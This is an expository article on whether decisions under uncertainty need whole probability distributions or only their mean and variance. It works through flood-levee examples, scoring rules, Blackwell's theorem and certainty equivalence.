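# Whole probability distributions versus mean and variance in decisions under uncertainty

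## Forecasts, losses and best actions

The simplest forecast of an uncertain quantity, such as next month's sales or the height of a river on Friday, is a single number. A fuller forecast adds a measure of how far the outcome is likely to fall from that number, and the fullest gives a probability to every value the quantity might take. Statisticians, economists, meteorologists and operations researchers (who study how organisations should plan and use their resources) disagree about how much of this information a good decision needs, and in particular about whether an average and a measure of spread can replace the whole set of probabilities.

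The fullest kind of forecast is a predictive distribution. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) defines it as the probability distribution of a future value, given past data and whatever the forecaster can observe about the new case. For a continuous quantity, such as a river level, the distribution is described by a curve called the density, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them.

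The mean of a probability distribution is the probability-weighted average of its possible values. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, which has the same units as the outcome. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. The outcome exceeds the 0.9 quantile one time in ten, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. The tails are the parts far from the centre, where rare large or small values lie. Shape refers to the features that the mean and variance don't determine, such as lopsidedness, multiple peaks and heavy tails.

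The mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, determine every other probability. The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* gives an example from demand forecasting, with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 20. Demand then has a 38.3% chance of landing between 490 and 510, and a 95% chance of landing between 460.8 and 539.2. These figures are correct only if demand is normally distributed. Forecast errors for a slow-selling item tend to be lopsided, because demand cannot fall below zero.

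### From a forecast to an action

A forecast is not yet a decision. To get from one to the other, the decision maker has to know what each mistake costs. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists the classical ingredients: the outcomes that might occur, the probability distributions a forecaster might hold about them, the actions open to the decision maker, and a loss function L(a, y), which gives the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over the predictive distribution:

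expected loss of a = ∫ L(a, y) f(y) dy

Here f is the density. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the integral becomes the sum of each loss times its probability. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Gneiting calls this action by its traditional name, the Bayes act.

Suppose, for example, that the action is a guess a at y, and the loss is the squared error (a − y)². The expected loss is (a − μ)² + σ², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. So the best guess is the mean, and the variance is the expected loss that remains. If the loss is instead the absolute error |a − y|, the best guess is the median. Which feature of the distribution matters therefore depends on the loss. Squared error is convenient, but it matches the actual losses of few people who use forecasts. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023), a paper on economic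 forecasting, gives this as the reason for always producing complete probabilistic forecasts.

### The average outcome and the outcome at the average

The most familiar complaint about forecasts that leave out the full distribution is about those that give only the mean. In the newspaper article *The Flaw of Averages*, Savage (2000) imagines a product manager who expects annual demand for a new microchip to be between 50,000 and 150,000 units, with an average of 100,000. His boss wants one number, so the manager gives him the average. The boss plans a plant that can make exactly 100,000 units, calculates a profit of $10 million in a spreadsheet, and tells the board to expect that profit on average.

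A profit forecast of $10 million, based on average demand of 100,000 chips, is too high. Low demand pulls profit below $10 million, while high demand adds nothing because the plant cannot make more than 100,000 chips. In a simplified case, if demand is equally likely to be 50,000 or 150,000 chips and each chip sold earns $100, profit is either $5 million or $10 million and averages $7.5 million.

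Jensen's inequality states that if a function g is concave (its graph bends downward), the average of g(Y) is never more than g at the average of Y, and if g is convex (its graph bends upward), it is never less. The two are always equal only if g is a straight line. Profit in the chip example is concave because it rises with demand and then stays flat once demand reaches the plant's capacity.

This result shows that the mean alone is not enough, although people sometimes cite it as settling the case for whole distributions. Savage himself credits Harry Markowitz, who built a theory of investment on risk as well as average return, with a blow against the flaw. But a forecast that includes the spread can still leave out information that affects average profit. In the simplified chip example, the standard deviation is 50,000. A different chip that flops completely one time in five and otherwise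 sells 125,000 has the same mean of 100,000 and the same standard deviation. Yet the same plant earns $8 million on average from this chip instead of $7.5 million, entirely because the distribution has a different shape.

### A levee and two forecasts

The shape of a distribution matters far more when a decision depends on a rare event. Suppose a river's forecast peak has a mean of 3.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the levee protecting the town is 4.5 m high. The top of the levee is three standard deviations above the mean. If the distribution is normal, the water has about a 0.13% chance of reaching it, or one in 740.

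But suppose the peak depends mainly on whether an ice jam upstream gives way, and the river will peak at 2.83 m with probability 0.9 and at 4.5 m with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.9 × 2.83 + 0.1 × 4.5, or about 3.0 m. The variance is 0.9 × 0.17² + 0.1 × 1.5², or about 0.25 m², so the standard deviation is about 0.5 m. The mean and variance match those of the normal forecast, but the chance that the water reaches the top is 10%, roughly 74 times higher than under that forecast.

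By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of an outcome at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is one in ten for k = 3. Pinelis (2010) notes in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* that this bound is exact, because a distribution with just two values reaches it. The ice-jam forecast is that distribution for k = 3, so no forecast with the same mean and standard deviation can give a higher chance of an outcome that far above the mean.

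For any positive k, the chance that an outcome is at least k standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). To prove this, let Z be the number of standard deviations by which the outcome exceeds the mean, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity ((1 + kZ)/(1 + k²))² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z is at least k. The chance that Z is at least k is therefore no greater than the average of this quantity. Expanding the square gives an average of (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)², which is 1/(1 + k²). Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give this argument in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* and show that only the two-value distribution reaches the bound.

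A real river is not limited to two heights, and milder assumptions lower the bound, though not by much. Ion and colleagues work out the corresponding limits for several broad classes of distribution, and at 4.5 m their formulas give the following.

| What the forecaster knows besides the mean and standard deviation | Highest possible chance of reaching 4.5 m |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The distribution is symmetric | 5.6% |
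| It has a single peak | 4.4% |
| It is symmetric and has a single peak | 2.5% |
| It is normal | 0.13% (the exact chance) |

Most people mean little more by "bell-shaped" than symmetric with a single peak. A forecaster who knows that much, along with the mean and standard deviation, still cannot rule out that the river is 18 times as likely to reach the top as a normal distribution implies. The mean and standard deviation set no useful lower limit either, because a river that peaks at 2.5 m or 3.5 m with equal chances has the same mean and standard deviation and never reaches the top.

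### When to protect

Whether the difference between 0.13% and 10% matters depends on the costs. Meteorologists use a simple cost–loss model for this, which *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) sets out in detail. Protective action costs C whether or not the bad event occurs. If the event occurs and nobody has acted, the damage is Lp + Lu, where Lp is the damage protection would have prevented and Lu is the damage that happens regardless. If the event has probability p, the expected cost of acting is C + p·Lu, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p·(Lp + Lu). Since p·Lu appears in both, acting has the lower expected cost when p exceeds C/Lp, the cost of protection divided by the damage it avoids.

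If sandbagging the levee costs $2 million and would avoid $100 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the probability of that damage exceeds 2%. Under the normal forecast, doing nothing has an expected cost of about $135,000, so the town should not sandbag. Under the ice-jam forecast, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million, so the town should sandbag. Both forecasts have a mean peak of 3.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so the mean and standard deviation alone are not enough to choose the best action.

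For some towns, the mean and standard deviation would be enough. If protection cost 15% of the damage avoided, no distribution with this mean and standard deviation could justify it, because Cantelli's bound caps the probability of damage at 10%. The shape of the distribution matters only if protection costs less than 10% of the damage avoided. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson observes that a user who acts whenever a single forecast predicts bad weather does not assess risk, which includes the probability of the event as well as its impact.

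The 1997 Red River flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, is a well-known counterpart to the levee example. Savage (2002), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *The Flaw of Averages*, tells how officials planned around a forecast crest of 49 feet. The water broke through the dikes and drove 50,000 people from their homes. In *Service Delivery*, part of the US National Weather Service's review of its own performance, a survey team found that the 49-foot figure was roughly a median. At East Grand Forks, across the river, the water had reached or passed the equivalent figure in 6 of 12 earlier outlooks. But many users had treated the forecast as a maximum. It was also only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived, so some residents found it reassuring.

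The river crested at 54.35 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. A blizzard on April 5 and 6 had delayed the first proper crest forecast until April 14. On April 16, according to the National Weather Service's timeline, crews were told to build the levees up to 54.0 feet, 0.35 feet below the eventual crest. The National Weather Service's *North Central US Flooding Red River Basin April 1997* (1998) puts damage across the US part of the basin at about $4 billion.

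The Grand Forks flood is good evidence against planning on one number, but it is weaker evidence for using whole distributions than its frequent retelling suggests. Nobody in Grand Forks had a mean and a standard deviation to plan with, so the flood is not evidence that planning with them would have failed. The survey team also traced most of the forecast error to the conversion from flow to height, where the agency had extended its curve beyond any measured flow. The team called for outlooks at several levels of exceedance probability, which seems right, but a distribution based on the same extended curve might well have put very little probability on 54 feet.

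### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weaker of two claims often made together in this debate is that the correct whole distribution never leads to a worse decision, in expectation, than a summary of it. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives a standard version, that knowledge of the true distribution, together with correct inference, leads to the decision with minimal expected loss. This is true almost by definition, because someone who works from a summary must still pick one of the available actions, and none has a lower expected loss than the best one. The claim does not establish how large the advantage is, and in the town where protection costs 15% of the damage, it is zero.

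The weak claim also depends heavily on the distribution being correct. If a town uses the ice-jam forecast when its river follows the normal curve, it will spend $2 million to avoid an expected $135,000 of damage. It would have done better using only the mean and standard deviation and assuming a normal curve. Forecast probabilities do go wrong in this way. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which half of a set of simulated weather futures contain an event that then occurs only 40% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) warns that probability forecasts do not reach their full value without it. Calibration matters more in some parts of the distribution than in others. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a paper on weather-dependent decisions, locates the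 need for it where the costs of two actions cross, which for the levee is at 4.5 m. Errors in how a forecast divides probability between 2.6 m and 2.9 m do no harm as long as the probability of reaching 4.5 m is right.

No theorem can establish the strong claim that whole distributions lead to materially better decisions in practice. The claim holds only if the shape of the distribution changes the result noticeably, forecasters can predict that shape well enough for their forecasts to be worth following, and people (or the software acting for them) use the extra information properly.

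Four positions recur in the literature on how much of a probability distribution a decision maker needs. Many forecasters would report the whole distribution, because users put uncertainty information to what the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) calls an "almost unbounded variety" of uses, and no forecaster can know them all in advance. Others hold that mean and variance are enough for most purposes, as in Markowitz's mean–variance approach to investment, which compares uncertain prospects by those two numbers alone. A third group would forecast only what the decision uses, which in the newsvendor problem (choosing how much to stock once, before demand is known) is a single quantile. Sceptics reply that the distribution's shape cannot be known in the tails, where it matters most, because the record there holds few cases or none. They argue that a decision maker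 should look instead for an action that works acceptably under every shape the evidence allows.

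## The case for the whole distribution

The main argument for reporting a whole distribution is that the forecaster seldom knows what people will use the forecast for. A national weather service sends one rainfall forecast to farmers, airlines, dam operators and people planning weddings, whose loss functions differ. Even a forecaster with a single client may not know the client's costs, which can be confidential (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*). A user who has the distribution can work out their own best action without revealing their loss function.

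Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, credit the statistician Philip Dawid, writing in 1984, with the view that forecasts should be probability distributions over future events. In 2015, Ehm and colleagues described a broad consensus across disciplines in favour of this view, but noted that many organisations still ask for a single number out of tradition or for ease of communication.

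Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) show in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that the correct distribution is at least as good as any other forecast for every user, whatever their loss function. A forecaster can therefore aim for it without knowing what those loss functions are.

### Why a shorter summary fails someone

Could a summary serve everyone just as well? A bet on a single threshold is enough to show that it can't.

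Suppose two different distributions have the same summary, such as the same mean and variance or the same handful of quantiles. Let F(t) and G(t) be the probabilities they give to an outcome of t or less. These probabilities, taken over all t, determine a distribution completely, so F(t) and G(t) must differ at some t. Suppose G(t) is larger there, and someone is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the outcome is t or less, at a price q between F(t) and G(t). Buying the ticket earns G(t) − q on average under G, which is positive, and F(t) − q under F, which is negative. They should therefore buy under G and refuse under F. But someone who has only the summary has the same information in both cases, so they will make the same choice in both and be wrong in one. Tossing a coin to decide would make them wrong half the time in each case.

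Suppose a quantity has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If it is normally distributed, it has about a 16% chance of being 90 or less. If it is always either 90 or 110, with equal chances, it has a 50% chance of being 90 or less. A ticket that pays $100 when the outcome is 90 or less is therefore worth about $16 in the first case and $50 in the second. Someone who buys it for $33 loses about $17 on average in the first case and gains $17 in the second, and the mean and standard deviation are not enough to tell which case applies.

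Many ordinary decisions work like such a ticket. Sandbagging a levee costs a fixed sum and prevents damage if the water gets high enough. Ehm and colleagues analyse a version from prediction markets, in which a bettor loses the stake if the outcome is at or below a threshold and collects a larger sum if it is above. A bettor who stakes $20 to collect $100 should enter whenever the 0.8 quantile of their distribution lies above the threshold. This bettor needs only that quantile, but someone who faces different odds needs a different one. A forecaster who wants to cover all possible odds therefore has to supply every quantile, which amounts to the whole distribution.

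The proof shows that a damaging bet exists, but not that anyone faces it, and the damage may be slight. A wrong decision about the ticket costs at most the gap between F(t) and G(t) for each dollar of payout, so if F and G never differ by more than one percentage point, it costs at most a cent on the dollar. The proof also applies only if both distributions are real possibilities. If everybody knows that the outcome is normally distributed, a forecaster who reports the mean and variance has given the whole distribution.

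### Blackwell's theorem

In papers published in 1951 and 1953, David Blackwell developed a theory of which sources of information are better than others. He called such a source an experiment. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) gives a modern definition, in which an experiment assigns to each possible state of the world a probability distribution over the results that someone might observe. Medical tests and forecasting systems are both experiments in this sense. Anyone can degrade an experiment by adding noise, which means scrambling its results in a way that doesn't depend on the true state.

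According to Blackwell's theorem, source A is at least as good as source B for every decision maker, whatever their beliefs and losses, if and only if B is a scrambled version of A. If B is a scrambled version of A, a person who has A can do the scrambling themselves and then copy whatever the user of B would have done. More surprisingly, if B is not a scrambled version of A, B is the better source for some decision. Many pairs of sources therefore cannot be ranked, because neither is a scrambled version of the other and each is better for somebody.

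Reducing a distribution to its mean and variance gives different forecasts the same summary, so no one who uses the information correctly can gain from the reduction. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (De Heide, 2026) proves when no one loses from it either. With finitely many states and possible observations, a reduction of the data leaves the lowest achievable expected loss unchanged for every finite decision that might come later if and only if the reduction is sufficient. This means that, once the reduced value is known, the remaining detail has the same probabilities whatever the true state. For example, the number of heads in ten tosses of a possibly biased coin is sufficient. Given seven heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information about the bias.

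In the harder half of the proof, de Heide constructs a user who is worse off with the reduced data. If the reduction is not sufficient, no scrambling step can rebuild the probabilities of the original data from the reduced version. The set of probabilities that such steps can produce is closed and convex (it has no dents), and the original lies outside it, so a flat surface separates the two, much as the ticket price separated F(t) from G(t). De Heide turns the coefficients of that surface into a table of losses. Under those losses, a person with the full data does strictly better than anyone with the reduced version.

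The theorem also shows how much a forecaster can safely discard. Here the unknown state is the future outcome, and the data are everything the forecaster has observed. Under De Heide's result, the forecaster can merge two sets of observations only if their likelihoods, meaning the probabilities of those observations under each possible outcome, are proportional. By Bayes' rule, those are exactly the sets of observations that lead to the same predictive distribution. A forecaster can therefore discard the satellite images, gauge readings and model runs and keep only the predictive distribution without leaving any later user worse off. Merging two different predictive distributions would leave some user worse off.

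De Heide presents this as a boundary case. It is an extreme one because "every finite decision" includes a great many that no one will ever face. She notes that coarser reductions may be enough for a restricted set of losses, or for users who can tolerate a small shortfall, which is the idea behind approximate sufficient statistics.

Her second result concerns how many more observations are needed when data are collected before anyone has chosen the question. She considers several independent streams of noisy observations, with a questioner who names the stream of interest only after sampling has stopped. With m streams, the best procedure needs exactly m times as many observations on average as it would for a single stream known in advance. De Heide says this increase does not apply whenever options are kept open, because it depends on each observation being informative about at most one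 stream. A forecaster of a single quantity is much better placed, since the same record of past rainfall is informative about every rainfall threshold.

### Farmers and the monsoon

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) applies Blackwell's theorem to the start of the rainy season in India. Farmers who plant after the first rains may lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The forecaster cannot tell each farmer what to do, because the right choice depends on the farmer's irrigation, seed and other income, which the forecaster cannot see. A 30% chance that the early rains are a false start may be too much for a family that lives off its fields but acceptable to one with a secure wage. If the forecast says only that the true onset will not come in the next two weeks, both families get the same advice.

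The paper's first proposition is that, if forecasts are well calibrated, each farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no forecast made from them. For any set of probabilities, the best action under them does at least as well, on average over those probabilities, as the action the yes-or-no forecast would have prompted. Calibration ensures that the weather follows the stated probabilities, so averaging over all the forecasts the system might issue gives the result.

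The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The model has finitely many weather states, and the forecaster must commit to sending the forecast before seeing it. Farmers either take the probabilities at face value or combine them correctly with what they already know. Each farmer's payoff depends on the weather and their own choice but not on what other farmers do, which is doubtful if thousands of them change crops on the same advice and move the market price. The calibration condition is also strict, because across all the occasions when the system issues a particular set of probabilities, each kind of weather must occur exactly as often as stated. Nobody can check this in full. Aitken and colleagues check it approximately by sorting the forecast probabilities into ten groups and comparing each group's average with the observed frequency.

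"Better off" here refers to how the farmer values the results, which may not match their income. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, or 81 and 16 with insurance. Droughts come one year in ten, and the farmer values income at its square root, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Without a forecast, the farmer does best to skip the insurance, averaging 90 in income and 9 in utility. A forecast that rules out drought in 80% of years and puts the chance at 50% in the rest lets the farmer buy insurance only in the risky years. Average utility rises to 9.3, while average income falls slightly, to 89.7. An evaluator who looked only at income would conclude that the forecast had made the farmer worse off.

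Guaranteeing that a forecast is better than no forecast at all takes more than guaranteeing that it is better than a yes-or-no message. The paper's second proposition adds the condition that the forecast must include any information that farmers already have and assume the forecaster has used. In one region, historical records give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. But farmers can see whether the rains have already come, and if they haven't by that date, the chance for the coming week is 42%. The 9% figure is a fair summary of past years, but a farmer who replaced their own judgement with it would be worse off. The forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent to 38 million farmers in 2025 accounted for this by updating the historical odds as the season went on.

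### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery illustrate this with a simulation. Each day the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and reports that second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and reports the long-run distribution every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' probabilities match the observed frequencies, but the climatological forecast gives no information about the particular day.

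The missing quality is sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Probabilistic forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) states the same aim but adds that the forecaster can use only the information available.

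Ehm and colleagues compare two methods using 5,136 hourly forecasts from 2003 for a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. Each method forecast the 0.9 quantile of wind speed two hours ahead, which the wind should stay below 90% of the time. It did so 89.7% of the time with the first method and 90.9% with the second, so both were close to the target. The forecast quantiles averaged 9.2 metres per second for the first method and 9.7 for the second. Since wind speed cannot be negative, the first method covered about 90% of outcomes with a narrower range, from zero to the forecast, and was therefore sharper.

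Diebold and colleagues devised a way to check the calibration of a whole distribution. For each forecast, they record the probability it gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are correct, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. They tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1979 to 1995. A standard normal forecast that never changed produced far too many values in the middle and at the two ends, because the market had more quiet days and more extreme days than the forecast allowed for. Letting the variance change from day to day removed most of the problem. Replacing the normal curve with a heavier-tailed one brought a slight further improvement. In this test, a better forecast of the variance improved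 calibration more than a better forecast of the shape.

An even spread of values does not prove that the forecasts are correct. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example, first proposed by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster gives each day's task at random to one of three assistants. One assistant always sets the mean too high, another sets it too low, and the third makes the distribution too wide. Over 10,000 simulated days the errors nearly cancel, and the values look evenly spread. But every forecast is wrong, so a user who acts on one is relying on the wrong probabilities.

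### Scoring a whole distribution

Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters on calibration and sharpness together. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) describes a scoring rule as a loss function for a decision in which the action is the forecast itself. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F, and strictly proper if reporting anything else gives a worse expected score.

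Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the outcome y that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome of z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. If a forecast gives equal chances to 2 m and 4 m and the outcome is 2 m, the CRPS is 0.5 m. A forecast of exactly 3 m would score 1 m, because for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

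Improper scoring rules can reward the wrong forecaster. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares simulated forecasters whose true ranking is known. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked them correctly. A simple linear score, which is improper, ranked a pessimistically biased forecaster first, ahead of one who had the same information and used it correctly.

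Results that Ehm and colleagues set out also give the CRPS a meaning in terms of decisions. For a fixed threshold z, let p be the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less. Suppose many users would each lose $1 if that event happened while they were unprotected. Protection costs θ dollars, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the users. Each user buys protection if p is greater than θ.

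If the event does not happen, everyone with θ below p has wasted θ, which adds up over the crowd to ∫ θ dθ from 0 to p, or p²/2. If the event does happen, everyone with θ above p has lost $1 when they could have paid θ. Their avoidable loss is 1 − θ each, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. Doubling either total gives the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened. The CRPS integrates this score over every possible threshold, so it equals twice the crowd's avoidable loss added up over those thresholds.

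This is the best justification for ranking forecasters by one number when their users are unknown. But it assumes a hypothetical mix of users, and gives only a fiftieth of the weight to those whose protection costs less than 2% of the damage, for whom rare disasters matter most. No score is neutral between users, because each assumes its own mix. Ehm and colleagues show that the logarithmic score for a yes-or-no event corresponds to weights of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the cost of protection as a fraction of the damage. These weights are largest for users with very cheap or very expensive protection.

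### When the forecasts are imperfect

The main objection to using whole distributions is that the guarantee covers only correct forecasts, which forecasters hardly ever have. Diebold and colleagues acknowledge this in the same paper and prove that no ranking of two incorrect distributions can satisfy every user. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and the other has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who has to guess the outcome, and is judged by squared error, needs only the mean and so does better with the first forecast. Another user, judged the same way, has to guess the *square* of the outcome, which is 1 on average. The first forecast leads this user to guess 4 and the second leads to a guess of 2, so this user does better with the second.

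A forecast can be "correct" even if the forecaster doesn't know everything. Ehm and colleagues cite a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert: if two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster is at least as good for every user. Patton (2019) shows in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper scoring rules are sure to rank two distribution forecasts the same way if one forecaster's information includes the other's, both models have the right form, and neither contains errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Patton proves similar results for forecasts of a mean or a quantile.

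In one of Patton's examples, two forecasters each use their own signal perfectly to forecast the mean. One sees an ordinary signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other sees a crisis signal, which is absent 95% of the time and otherwise indicates a fall of 5. The crisis forecaster is better under loss functions that put most weight on low outcomes, and the other forecaster is better under those that put most weight on high ones.

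In a simulation of daily share returns, Patton compared a forecaster who tracked changes in the average with one who tracked changes in volatility. For the 0.05 quantile, the volatility forecaster did better under every loss function tried. For the 0.25 quantile, the winner depended on the loss function. The winner can also depend on the scoring rule when the forecasts are whole probability distributions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes in which the best forecast under a quadratic score differs from the best under a logarithmic one, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) reports similar differences between strictly proper scores.

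Ehm and colleagues propose a way to check whether one forecast is at least as good as another for all users. Their Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each forecast's average loss against the threshold at which a user's decision would change. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good for every user whose decision depends on the quantity being forecast. If the curves cross, different users should prefer different forecasts.

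One study compared two sets of US inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, one from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a survey of households. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the households at high ones, perhaps because the households' forecasts were closer during the high inflation that lasted until 1992. But the differences were within the margin of error at every threshold, so this pattern may be due to chance. For recessions, the professionals' probabilities beat those from a model based on interest rates at every threshold over 186 quarters, although the advantage was statistically clear only for users with cheap protection. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 events, one forecaster was at least as good as the other for every user in only 3 of the 45 possible pairs. Evidently the better forecaster often depends on the user, though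 not always, and short records make it hard to tell real differences from chance.

The objection is a strong argument against the idea that a published distribution will serve every user well, but a weaker one for publishing a summary instead. If a distribution is wrong, its mean and variance may be wrong too, and users of the summary still have to get the missing probabilities from somewhere.

Diebold and colleagues suggest using past errors to correct forecast distributions. If outcomes have landed in the lowest tenth of the distribution twice as often as they should, the forecaster can double the probability given to that range in the next forecast. This may work well with thousands of daily share returns. The researchers warn that with a small sample the corrected forecast may be no better than the original, and most forecasters of floods and other rare events have only small samples.

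Patton recommends telling forecasters exactly which loss function will be used to evaluate them, so that they can make their unavoidable errors where the loss is smallest. Ehm and colleagues call this "a very valid point" but observe that it doesn't help a national weather centre, which serves many users and has no single loss function to announce. A shop deciding how many coats to order does have a single loss function it can give its forecaster.

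## The case that mean and variance are enough

When the loss function is known, the best decision sometimes depends on only one or two numbers from the probability distribution. This is exactly true in a few cases. In others it is an approximation, and Harry Markowitz relied on approximation when he defended choosing investments by mean and variance.

### When the mean is enough

The mean is enough when the payoff is a straight-line function of the uncertain quantity. A farmer with 40 tonnes of wheat to sell next month will earn, on average, 40 times the mean price per tonne. If the farmer cares only about average income, the mean price is all they need to know about next month's price to choose between waiting and accepting a fixed offer today.

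The mean is also enough under squared-error loss, and in the 1950s economists extended that result to decisions that run over many periods. Suppose a factory starts the month with x units in stock, makes u more and receives orders for D. Production costs u², and leftover stock or unfilled orders cost (x + u − D)². If demand has mean μ and variance σ², the expected cost is

u² + (x + u − μ)² + σ²

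The best output is (μ − x)/2, whatever the variance or shape of the demand distribution. The lowest expected cost is (μ − x)²/2 + σ², which is quadratic in the opening stock x. A manager planning two months ahead can therefore add the second month's lowest expected cost to the first month's cost, and the total is still quadratic in first-month demand. Uncertainty again adds only a constant, and the same step can be repeated backward through any number of months.

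This property is called certainty equivalence, a term Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, identified conditions under which the best first-period decision is the one a planner would make if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe the result as a two-step recipe in which the planner solves the problem as if the future were known, then puts in the best forecasts. They show that a planner who distrusts their own model can keep the first step and change only the forecasts. Operations researchers have used the idea in factories. Bricker's lecture notes describe a model by Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Simon in which a manager chooses production and workforce levels period by period.

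The conditions are strict. Quadratic costs count ten extra coats as just as bad as ten too few, which is wrong for most shops. The uncertainty must also be about something that adds to the outcome, such as demand, not about how well the action works. Suppose a planner wants to raise output by 1, and each unit of stimulus raises it by an uncertain amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The expected squared miss is smallest at 1/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8 units of stimulus, so here the variance matters too.

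Acting on the mean can lead to a poor decision when the conditions fail. Lecture notes titled *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which a variable is nearly always −1 but very rarely so large that its mean is 0. The action that would be best if the variable were 0 has nearly three times the expected cost of the best action.

Limits on what the decision maker can do need not spoil the result. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, show that the mean is still enough under a constraint if the loss is of a type called a Bregman loss. For a single quantity, it has the form

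L(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

where φ is a smooth, strictly convex function. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². The term φ(y) doesn't involve the action, and the only other place where the outcome appears is in a straight-line term. Two distributions with the same mean therefore rank all actions identically, whether or not some of the actions are off limits.

The best inventory decision can depend on the variance of demand as well as its mean. In Hu and Kang's example, a company has 85 units to divide between two stores with mean demands of 40 and 60. A lost sale costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and a leftover unit costs 1 at either. If the standard deviations of demand are 20 and 10, the best split is 51.1 and 33.9. If they are about 6.7 and 30, with the same means, the best split is 45.9 and 39.1. A rule based only on the means gives the same split both times,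 so it can't be best in both cases. One such rule, which gives each store 7.5 units less than its mean demand, costs 35% more than the best split in the first case.

This example counts against using the mean alone, but not against using the mean and variance together. Hu and Kang use gamma distributions, a skewed family in which the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. A manager who knew that the distributions were gamma, and knew their means and variances, would get the split exactly right.

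### When the mean and variance are enough

Most work on mean and variance concerns investors, who care about risk as well as average return. Economists usually describe an investor by a utility function u(x), which gives the value of ending up with x. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u.

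If utility is quadratic, with u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is 2aμ − μ² − σ², which depends only on the mean μ and variance σ². But this function peaks at x = a, and beyond that point more money makes the investor worse off.

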